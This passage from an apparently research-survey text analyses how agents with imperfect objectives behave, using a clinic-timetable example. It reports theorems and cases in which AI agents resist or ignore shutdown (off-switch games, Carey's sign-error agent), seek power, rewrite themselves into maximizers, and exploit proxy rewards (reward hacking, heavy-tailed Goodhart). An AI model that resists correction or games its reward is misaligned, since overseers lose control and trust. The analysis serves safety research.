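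*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, from a two-month internship project, tests the idea on agents that have to learn about their environment. The preliminary results were mixed overall but promising for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

### Could a satisficer build a maximizer?

Stuart Armstrong's 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* argues that a satisficer, an agent that is satisfied once its expected utility reaches some level, may be no safer than a maximizer. If a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximizer is an easy way to reach that level, because a maximizer of the same utility does at least as well in expectation.

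A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses she gets 10. As a satisficer, she knows she would accept the 9, so her expected prize is 8.5. As a maximizer, she would refuse it, and her expected prize would be 9. If she could commit to a complete plan before the toss, she wouldn't have to rewrite herself, but the only acceptable plan would be the maximizer's.

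Other commenters objected that a satisficer is indifferent between acceptable plans, so it has no reason to become a maximizer. That is correct when an ordinary plan is acceptable, so Armstrong's title is too strong. But the indifference is itself dangerous, because the definition gives the agent no reason to avoid a plan that involves a maximizer. An upper limit on the target helps a little, because an aspiration-based agent that wants an expected total of exactly 9 paperclips would overshoot if it handed everything over to an agent that makes as many as it can.

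MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize. If people very rarely respond to a task by building a maximizer, the quantilizer will rarely do so either. With *q* = 0.1, a response that occurs once in a million times in the base distribution occurs at most once in 100,000 times in the quantilizer's choices. But an agent that runs for years makes many such choices. Demski and Garrabrant also point out that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers when it improves itself or builds other agents.

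### Power-seeking without maximizing

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that milder optimization is enough. Power here means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes, which usually requires an agent to stay active and keep its options open. Earlier work by Turner and others showed that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, and the 2022 paper extends this result to agents that don't optimize.

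Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximizer survives under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under two and survives half the time under the other four. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 and a uniform base distribution is more likely to survive than to die under four of the six.

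A counting argument explains this. A rule is *retargetable* if, for every utility function that leads it to choose death, swapping the utilities of death and another outcome leads it to choose survival. There are two outcomes to swap with, so at least twice as many utility assignments lead to survival as to death. If survival made 500 times as many outcomes available, the ratio would be at least 500. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that maximize, minimize, satisfice or take the best of several random draws, and for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

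The theorem counts utility functions and doesn't give the probability that a real training process will produce a power-seeking agent. Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build such an agent.

The result is also limited for quantilizers because the proof assumes a uniform base distribution over outcomes. An agent that picked an outcome at random would already survive two times out of three, so much of the tendency comes from the base distribution. If the base distribution is human behaviour, and people very rarely try to seize control of the computers they work on, the cap of 1/*q* still holds. A satisficer has no such cap, and neither does an aspiration-based agent that picks at random among all the ways of meeting its target, since that rule depends only on expected totals. The theorem applies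 to that agent unless its safety criteria also depend on something else, such as how unusual an action is.

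## Averaging over objectives and asking which is right

A Bayesian would say that all these rules avoid the obvious step. If the clinic doesn't know which utility is right, it can give each candidate a probability, average the scores, and choose the timetable with the highest average:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(V) · V(*a*), summed over the candidate utilities V.

With the weights used earlier, 0.9 for V1 and 0.05 each for V2 and V3, A averages 83 and B averages 66, so the software still runs two-minute appointments. If V1 and V2 are the only candidates and V2 has probability *w*, A scores 100 − 300*w* and B scores 70 − 30*w*. The software switches from A to B when *w* exceeds one ninth, and from B to C when *w* exceeds 0.8.

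If the probabilities and scales are right, A is a good bet when the chance that health matters is 5 percent. It scores 240 points less than B if health matters, but 30 more if the count matters, which is 18 times as likely. Averaging doesn't itself add caution. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that planning with a distribution over reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. The average of the three utilities is a new proxy, and the software maximizes it as hard as it maximized V1.

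### Does a good prior make robust rules unnecessary?

The *AISC team report* describes the ideal case, in which an agent could put all the available information about its goals into one distribution. Maximizing the average would then be optimal, because the distribution would already account for any predictable overestimate by the proxy.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* argues that any good reason for using a worst-case rule is itself information, so the agent can include it in the average. Suppose one feature of the world out of a trillion trillion is essential, meaning that everything else is worthless if that feature falls below zero, and nobody knows which one it is. Taking the minimum over all the possibilities treats every feature as essential, so if one is already negative, the agent will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of repairing it. An average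 weights that feature by the small probability that it is the essential one.

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, Sims takes a similar view of worst-case methods in macroeconomics, calling them "appealing shortcut approximations" to Savage's theory rather than improvements on it. One way to judge such a shortcut is to work out which prior would justify it. Kuester and Wieland (2005) did this in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area* for a policy that guards against the worst of four economic models. The policy gave up only a moderate amount of expected performance, but the priors that would justify it strongly favoured one model. For the clinic, the least favourable prior behind randomized maximin gives a probability of zero to V1, the measure the manager chose, and few managers would accept that their own measure is certainly wrong.

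The usual reply is that the prior may not include the true objective. *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* concedes this, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of an AI system whose target mentions only world GDP and human survival. No function of those two quantities will make the system take happiness into account. But this isn't a reason to prefer the worst-case rule, since maximizing the minimum over V1 and V3 would also pick A.

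A better objection to averaging is that an agent can choose badly by the true utility even when that utility is on the list. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, one participant notes that an agent that gives equal weight to making paperclips and making staples has no particular reason to satisfy both. Another argues that the true utility needn't be on the list, provided that some listed utility vetoes every option the true one would veto. That condition protects an agent that obeys every veto, but not one that averages, because V2's 5 percent weight is too small to stop the agent from choosing A.

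According to the post, Bayesian estimates also aren't always *calibrated*, meaning an observer might be able to predict their errors. For example, options that an agent scores above 0.99 might be worth 0.5 on average. An agent that tracked its own record could correct this, but only for the kinds of options it had seen often.

A worst-case rule is clearly right when somebody chooses the worst case. A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives the example of a driver crossing a minefield laid by an enemy who anticipates the route. Nobody chose the managers' values to hurt the clinic's software, so this defence of the rule doesn't apply to the clinic. The Bayesian argument is convincing if the clinic can defend its probabilities. Under deep uncertainty it can't, and the choice between A and B depends on whether it assigns V2 a probability of 5 or 15 percent.

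### The reward function as evidence

*Inverse reward design* derives these probabilities from the proxy itself. Designers choose a reward function because it leads to good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the agent should treat it as evidence about what they wanted in those situations, not as a definition of what is good everywhere.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer with true utility V is more likely to write a proxy the better its results are under V in the training environment. Bayes' rule then gives

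P(V | proxy) ∝ P(V) · exp(β · V(*x*)) / Z(V),

where *x* is the behaviour that the proxy produces in training and β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Z(V) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written.

Suppose that two-minute appointments weren't possible when the managers wrote V1, and that they could have written V1, V2 or V3, which would have led the software to choose B, C and D respectively. With β = 0.1, managers who care about the count would write V1 with probability 0.84, those who care about health with probability 0.29, and those who care about speed with probability 0.06. If the three objectives were equally likely beforehand, the probability that V1 is the right one is now 71 percent, compared with 24 percent for V2 and 5 percent for V3. When A becomes available, its average score is 25 and B's is 60, so the software avoids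 A even if it uses plain averaging.

If A had been available all along, managers who cared about health would almost never have written a proxy that led to it, so the software would nearly rule out V2 and choose A instead. The same proxy is therefore much weaker evidence about timetables that the managers never considered.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a cautious planning step. The agent draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and chooses the plan with the best worst case over the sample. A minimum over reward functions depends on where each one has its zero, so the agent needs a reference point. Average behaviour in training worked best in their preliminary tests. For the clinic, the equivalent is to score every timetable by its gain over B. The worst cases are −240 for A, 0 for B, −20 for C and −30 for D, so the software keeps running B.

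"Inverse Reward Design" reports tests of the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer's reward didn't mention lava, which covered 5 percent of the test maps but was absent from the training map. In one version, the robot had a separate indicator for lava. In another, two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about lava, which looked like a target to one of them. In both, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

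In two harder versions, the robot received only 50-dimensional observations, with no lava indicator. Inverse reward design still worked well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the observations. When the reward depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, robots using inverse reward design and robots that took the reward literally both did worse. The classifier could label lava as a target, which misled the literal robots. Inverse reward design used terrain the classifier had already labelled, which made it harder to infer the true reward and the uncertainty about it.

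These experiments, now nine years old, show that the idea works in small worlds with linear rewards, but not that it would work for a large modern system, since the inference requires solving a planning problem for each reward considered. The robot also avoids anything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers' errors are random rather than systematic, and that the prior includes a good approximation to the true reward.

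Later work kept the basic method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward can come from a wider family than the proxies a designer can write, as long as the agent has a workable prior over that family. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes much the same choices for the planning step, such as taking the worst case for each state or for a whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the most important use of the posterior to be deciding what to ask the designer next.

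### What an answer is worth

With the original probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, suppose that the software can learn which utility is right before it chooses. It would then run A for the count, C for health or A for speed, and its expected score would be

0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × 45 + 0.05 × 60 = 95.25.

Without asking, the software would get 83 points, so the answer is worth 12.25 points. This is the *value of information*, and the software should ask if asking loses fewer points than that.

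All of the 12.25 comes from the possibility that health matters, in which case the answer would save 245 points. Asking whether the managers care about speed is worth nothing on its own, because the software would run A whether they said yes or no. An agent that is nearly sure of its objective has little reason to check it. If the probability of V2 were 0.1 percent instead of 5, learning the true utility would be worth only about a quarter of a point.

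### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) use the same reasoning to ask when an agent would let a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human allows the action exactly when U isn't negative, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0).

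1. Compared with acting at once, waiting gains the average of max(−U, 0), which is the harm that the human prevents.
2. Compared with switching itself off, the robot gains the average of max(U, 0).
3. The robot's incentive to wait is the smaller of these two gains. It is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative.

When the clinic's software is switched off, the receptionists plan the day. Compared with their average, A is worth 48.7 points more for the count, 239.5 less for health and 23 more for speed. On average, running A without asking is worth 33 points, and proposing it to a manager who knows what matters is worth 45.

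The result depends on the human's judgement. An autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. To see how much error the robot will tolerate, let G be the expected gain from the cases where the action is good, and L the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, waiting is worth (1 − ε)G − εL and acting at once is worth G − L. A robot that would otherwise act will therefore wait only if

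ε < L / (G + L).

For the clinic, G is 45 and L is 12, so the software asks if the manager is wrong less than 21 percent of the time. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example with a much lower limit. An assistant assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 for what a hotel booking is worth to its user. Here G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the assistant books without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 percent.

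An agent might also ask and then ignore the answer. In Neth's example, if 2 percent of answers are misleading, an assistant that is free to choose after hearing the answer will book the hotel even if the user says no. Overriding a mistaken person can be reasonable, as with the toddler, but only if the agent's prior is reasonable. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function. Neth objects that they would have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard.

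Neth also points out that the result assumes an expected utility maximizer that is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Ambiguity-averse agents, like the one that would pay not to learn whether Ellsberg's ball was yellow, may refuse free information.

Later versions of the game add further conditions. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the agent have different information. The agent always defers to a human who knows more and never to one who knows less, but giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human isn't fully rational, the agent keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that real agents usually treat their goals as settled. It adds that even an uncertain agent may disable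 the switch if it can get the same information elsewhere.

### When the agent's model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can cause deference to fail. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one case out of ten, the agent's reward function has a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

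In 5 percent of cases, the error is present and the risky action is harmful. The agent then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and ignores an instruction to shut down, because it expects a large reward for continuing. It loses 2.5 points on average from these cases, more than it can gain from all the others.

Carey's agent does better if its programmers hard-code it to obey the shutdown instruction. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut the agent down if it does anything else. This yields 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent finds a way to avoid the situation in which the human can press the button, the loss returns. Carey also considers giving the agent as much reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse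 off, but fails if it leaves the agent slightly better off.

A wrong prior can cause the same problem. If the clinic's software gives V2 a probability of zero, L is zero and asking has no expected benefit. Any chance that the manager will wrongly reject A then gives asking a lower expected value than not asking. The software's uncertainty protects the clinic only if it includes the possibility that V2 is right.

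*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent a small set of separate utilities and proves that these are enough to make it accept correction in a version of the partially observable game. The agent's willingness to be switched off then doesn't depend only on its doubts about the task.

An agent that learns its values from people may also have an incentive to influence what they tell it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, shows how to remove this incentive completely for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that such a design may be too restrictive.

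### Choosing questions by regret

An agent can also choose its questions without any probabilities. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. The agent finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret, along with the rival policy that could outperform it by the most under some reward within the bounds. It then asks about a reward that is both uncertain and important to one of these two policies. Each question asks whether the reward is at least as high as the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range.

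Suppose the clinic's software has only a range for each timetable's true value, from its lowest to its highest score in the three columns. Choosing C minimizes the maximum regret, which is 60 points because A could be worth 100 while C is worth 40. A's value is also the most uncertain, so the software asks the managers whether A is worth at least −50. If they say no, it can discard A, and the maximum regret falls to 30 points.

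Regan and Boutilier tested the method on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. It found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. When it finished, the reward ranges still had 68 percent of their original total width. In a problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 unknown rewards, regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The agent had asked about 12 percent of the rewards, while a version based on maximin had asked about 68 percent.

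This makes regret a good guide to which questions are worth asking. But the experiments assumed that every answer was correct, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. The initial bounds also have to contain the true values. If nobody had thought of V2, the software's bounds would put A's value between 60 and 100. It would choose A and ask whether B is worth at least 45. Managers who care about health would truthfully say no, since B is worth 40 to them. The software would then stop asking, because A would be the best timetable under every value its bounds still allowed.

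### What each approach has to know

Averaging over objectives requires probabilities and utilities with shared units. Moral philosophers have the same problem when they are unsure which ethical theory is right. One proposal is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, which means choosing the action with the highest average value across theories, weighted by the probability that each theory is correct. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* explains that this requires absolute values, not just a ranking of the options. Boutilier (2003) similarly warns that when averaging over a user's possible utility functions, the decision can depend on how each function is represented. Adding a constant to V2 leaves the ranking by average unchanged, but multiplying V2 by 2.5 lowers A's average to 68 and raises B's to 69, so the software switches to B.

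Choosing by the worst case requires no probabilities, but the objectives must share a zero as well as units. *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (Haskell, Huang and Xu, 2018) supplies the zero by scoring each option by its smallest gain over a benchmark, which somebody still has to choose. If the benchmark is the receptionists' average, C remains the best single timetable, with a smallest gain of −1.3 (on the count), but if the benchmark is B, the software always chooses B.

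A complete answer about the objective removes the need for a common scale. Once the managers say they care about health, the software can maximize V2 without comparing it to anything. Deciding whether to ask is harder, because 12.25 depends on the same probabilities and units as the average.

| | Averaging | Worst case | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the utilities | Needed | Not needed | Needed to calculate what an answer is worth |
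| Common scale | Shared units | Shared units and zero | Not needed after a complete answer |
| If V2 is missing from the list | Picks A | Picks A | A manager may still reject A |

The last entry is the main advantage of asking. A manager who sees a proposal for two-minute appointments can reject it for a reason that nobody gave the software. But if V2 is not among the objectives in the software's calculation, the software will assign no value to asking, so the clinic would have to require approval regardless of the calculation. The manager would also have to notice the problem, which is hard if the only information in the proposal is that A completes 100 appointments.

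## Errors in the objective that no decision rule can repair

When V2 is missing from the list, both averaging and worst-case reasoning lead the clinic's software to choose timetable A. Guarding against every utility function that anyone could hold would not solve this, because an agent that rules nothing out can't guarantee anything useful.

### Why the set can't include everything

Suppose an ambiguity set contains a utility function V and its mirror image *c* − V, where *c* is a constant. Whatever the agent does, its expected utilities under the two functions add up to *c*:

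E[V] + E[*c* − V] = *c*.

The smaller of the two therefore can't exceed *c*/2, so no policy, randomized or not, can guarantee more than that.

For the clinic, the mirror image of V1 with *c* = 140 gives 40 points to A, 70 to B, 90 to C and 100 to D. The clinic can guarantee at most 70 points, either by running B every day or by tossing a coin between A and D, the timetables with the highest and lowest counts. To guarantee more, it has to exclude V1 or its mirror image from the set. Every useful guarantee therefore depends on excluding some utility functions, which amounts to a claim about the true utility. A quantilizer's bound, for example, depends on the claim that the reference policy's average hidden cost is small.

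Measuring regret doesn't avoid the problem. Policy A has no regret under V1 and 60 points under the mirror image, D has 60 under V1 and none under the mirror image, and B has 30 under both. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 30 points, half that of the worst policy.

Tom Everitt and colleagues extend this to agents that learn as they act. In their no-free-lunch theorem, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, an agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, which may differ from the true reward. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each true reward function R with 1 − R and adjusts the corruption so that both produce the same observations. The agent therefore behaves identically in both cases, and its total true rewards over *t*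 steps in the two cases sum to *t*. For example, a household robot that gets a perfect reward reading in the shower cannot tell from its observations whether its sensor has short-circuited or is right about the shower and wrong about baking cakes.

One way to limit the loss is to assume that the proxy is never wrong by more than some amount ε. Maximizing the proxy then loses at most 2ε, because it can overrate the chosen option by ε and underrate the best one by ε. For V1 and V2, however, ε is 300, so the limit is 600 points, which is more than the whole gap between the best and worst timetables. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because it fails in all their examples, such as a boat-racing program that circles a lagoon collecting points and never finishes the race.

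They assume instead that errors may be large but are few: some states are known to be safe, and at most *q* of the others are corrupt. Even under this assumption, in an environment with no traps and plenty of high rewards, a Bayesian agent that maximizes expected true reward can still have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The agent settles on the state that looks best according to its prior, and if that state is corrupt, it never finds out.

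The agent can solve this problem and learn the whole true reward function if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct because at most *q* states are assumed to be corrupt. But a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere violates that assumption, and most of the observations would then be wrong.

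### Missing attributes

The clinic's proxy leaves out health. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses such omissions. In its model, true utility increases with each of L attributes, while the proxy increases with only some of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually requires lowering another.

If optimizing the proxy leads to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the agent could lower a missing attribute a little, spend the freed resources on one that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

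One of their examples is a website that ranks content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, so true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose no value can fall below zero and the site starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a true utility of 18. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, optimizing it can at first raise true utility to 20, with all four values at 5. Further optimization ends with revenue and engagement quality at 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a true utility of 14.1.

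The main theorem states when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that, for every level of utility *u*, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to any given *u* or below, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. If the condition fails, optimizing some incomplete proxy does not have this effect.

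Preference robust optimization assumes that the true utility is in the ambiguity set, and this assumption fails if every function in the set depends only on the listed attributes. Maximizing the worst case over the set doesn't correct for the missing attributes. The minimum of a finite list of continuous, increasing functions is itself continuous and increasing, so the worst-case score is another incomplete proxy, and an agent that maximizes it also drives the missing attributes to their lowest values.

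Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the condition in the main theorem is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a lower limit on the attribute missing from the proxy may prevent any loss. Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, neither can be negative, and 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. Maximizing happiness alone ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. This raises true utility slightly if both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if both start at 3. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can also fail under such functions.

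Neth replaces it with *Actual Balance*, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy to the end then leaves things worse than they were. This condition is easier to check than the original, and it fits the clinic if no number of appointments could make up for abandoning patients' health. But it applies only to the end state of optimization, so it can't be used to predict how soon the harm begins.

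Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The agent could hold every attribute missing from the proxy fixed, so that gains on the proxy are real gains. Or people could keep replacing the proxy as different attributes become important. Combined with holding the other attributes fixed, this leads to the best possible state under some further assumptions. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure or control the attributes they left out because they were hard to measure. A more modest remedy is to stop when things get worse, but the clinic would then need to notice a decline in health that takes a year to appear.

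Listing every attribute isn't sufficient either. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that increase with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at different rates. They prove that optimizing such a proxy can lower true utility to a level η if and only if some efficient state has true utility that low. A state is *efficient* if no attribute can rise without another falling. Timetable A is efficient because no other timetable completes as many appointments. The clinic's weighted average of V1, V2 and V3 increased with all three measures, and it still led to A.

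### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

Perhaps designers could settle for a proxy that is crude but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

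Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot definitely cleans or definitely skips each room, but it becomes hackable if the robot can randomize. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen for certain scores only 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5.

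Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If a set of policies includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities, then any two non-constant reward functions that are unhackable on that set rank all its policies identically. This is because expected reward is linear in the share of time the agent spends on each action in each state. Expected reward under each function therefore increases in one fixed direction, and unless the two directions coincide, some small change in policy raises one and lowers the other.

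The theorem also applies to the set of policies within a fixed margin of the proxy's maximum. Even among these policies, a higher proxy score can mean a lower true score, so a satisficing agent may be wrong to assume that reaching a target on the proxy is good enough.

For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues found that unhackable pairs with different rankings always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly, because the result fails when all the policies lie on one line. For example, if the clinic can only mix C and D, any utility rises steadily with the share of C, falls steadily or stays constant. Two non-constant utilities therefore rank the mixtures in the same order or in reverse order.

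The same paper applies the idea to wrong models of how the world works. When policies can vary over time, any two models that rank policies differently will rank some pair in opposite orders, unless one of the models ranks all policies equally. Restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't guarantee that a useful exception exists. As a partial solution, the paper defines a weaker safety condition and derives a planning horizon within which an agent satisfies it.

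It also proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would reverse it too, but that some reversals caused by a wrong reward could not be caused by any wrong model. Suppose the true reward is given for one action and the proxy reward for another, regardless of the state. The best action under the true reward then always differs from the best action under the proxy, and no mistake about the consequences of actions can reproduce that difference. This is the general form of the problem with timetable A, which no ambiguity set over states could correct.

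These results rule out proxies that are safe to optimize in every direction, but the damage from optimizing a proxy may still be limited. The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversal even if the reversal is tiny or involves a policy that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, and that would count as a reversal.

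### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty limits how far an agent moves from its reference policy, but a small KL divergence doesn't always mean a small change in average reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy as the true utility plus an error. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

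Suppose all of a language model's answers have the same true utility, and the chance that the proxy's error exceeds *t* is 1/*t*³ for *t* above 1. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the model raises this probability to one in 100,000 and leaves everything else in proportion, its average proxy score rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.0003, which is the new probability times the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, minus a small correction. With an error threshold of 1,000, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 0.15, so the model can exploit rarer errors with less divergence.

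If the chance of exceeding *t* were *e*⁻ᵗ, a 15-point gain would require a KL divergence of at least 12. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed, like this one, and independent of the true utility, and the true utility is also light-tailed and has no upper limit.

Heavy-tailed error breaks the assumption behind the adversary that Brekelmans and colleagues found in the KL penalty. Their guarantee covers only rewards for which exp(error/λ) averages at most 1 under the reference policy, where λ is the penalty strength. With a heavy-tailed error, this average is infinite for every λ, so the true reward is never in the set the guarantee covers. Adding a constant to the true reward could have brought V2 into the set, but here it leaves the average infinite.

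Limiting the agent to high-scoring answers from the reference policy, as a quantilizer does, also stops helping if the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the score threshold rises, the average true utility of the answers above it returns to the reference policy's average, so the agent does no better or worse than that policy.

It isn't clear that today's reward models have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually high. Producing the best string they found 1 percent of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of less than 0.03 points. But this evidence concerns the scores, not the errors, and the errors are probably not independent of quality.

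A stronger penalty is a good answer to heavy tails. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with *Rényi divergence*,

D_α = log E[(density ratio)^α] / (α − 1), with the average taken under the reference policy and α > 1.

At α = 2, the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. In the example with a million-point error, chi-squared is about 100 million while KL is 0.0003. If the clinic capped chi-squared at 1, the proxy's average could rise by at most one standard deviation, or 0.87 points, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any fixed Rényi divergence the proxy's average can rise only by a finite amount if the chance of a score further than *t* from the average falls at least as fast as exp(−(*t*/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. This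 condition allows many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/*t*³.

They tested the penalty on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, after making the tails of its reward heavier by raising scores to powers of up to 10. Higher values of α kept the proxy more closely in line with a stronger reward model that served as the true reward, while KL gave unstable results. The experiment supports the remedy, but the heavy tails were artificial, so it doesn't show how often anyone needs the remedy. The theorem limits only how far the proxy can rise, and the true utility can still fall when the proxy rises modestly.

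### Situations the reference policy never meets

Guarantees based on density ratios, such as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for correlated proxies, assume that the agent does only what the reference policy sometimes does. Even when that assumption holds, they are almost worthless if the agent often does something the reference policy does very rarely. If the receptionists had run A on one day in 10,000, an agent that ran it every day would have a density ratio of 10,000, and a bound proportional to that ratio would allow 10,000 times the receptionists' average hidden cost.

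An agent can keep to what the reference policy does only while circumstances allow it. Suppose a new virus causes an outbreak and the receptionists' records contain none. Every timetable the software could run that day is outside the records, so the penalty is infinite for all of them and can't be used to choose between them. The software could ask the receptionists what they would do, but a correlation between the count and patients' health on ordinary days is no evidence of one during an outbreak.

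More thorough checks against familiar cases can still miss a disastrous error in the proxy. Cross and colleagues consider a test of an agent's utility function on random states of a continuous world. The function passes if the probability that it differs from the true utility by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some function passes the test but leads an unlimited optimizer to the worst possible state. To prove this, they add a very thin spike to the true utility at its worst point. The spike contains the new function's maximum but occupies so little of the world that sampling almost never finds it.

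In a finite world, a single wrong score can be enough to make the worst option rank highest. One of their examples is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. Three settings are worth 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to people, and the fourth is worth 0 because it causes a crash. A proxy that scores the first three correctly but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the settings. That share shrinks exponentially as switches are added.

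The bad case can appear in the record, as timetable A showed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for a language model. The reward ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the worst answer, which appears only 2 percent of the time.

Cross and colleagues say they prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. A function with a spike at exactly the worst point is unnatural, and machine learning tends to favour simple functions. Estimating the probability of such a proxy would require a distribution over the functions that training might produce, which nobody has. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting optimization, for example with quantilizers. This is a reasonable answer to thin spikes, because a quantilizer's cap keeps the chance of selecting one very low. It doesn't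 help in an outbreak, when the reference record contains nothing to sample from.

### The regress

The managers who wrote V1 left out health. They would also write the list of rival utilities, set the radius and the target, and decide whose behaviour to use as the reference. If health didn't occur to them the first time, they may miss it again. The clinic could guard against a badly chosen ambiguity set by considering several, but the managers would have to choose those too. They can't end this regress by including everything, because of the *c*/2 argument. Adding more judges doesn't end it either if the judges share the same error.

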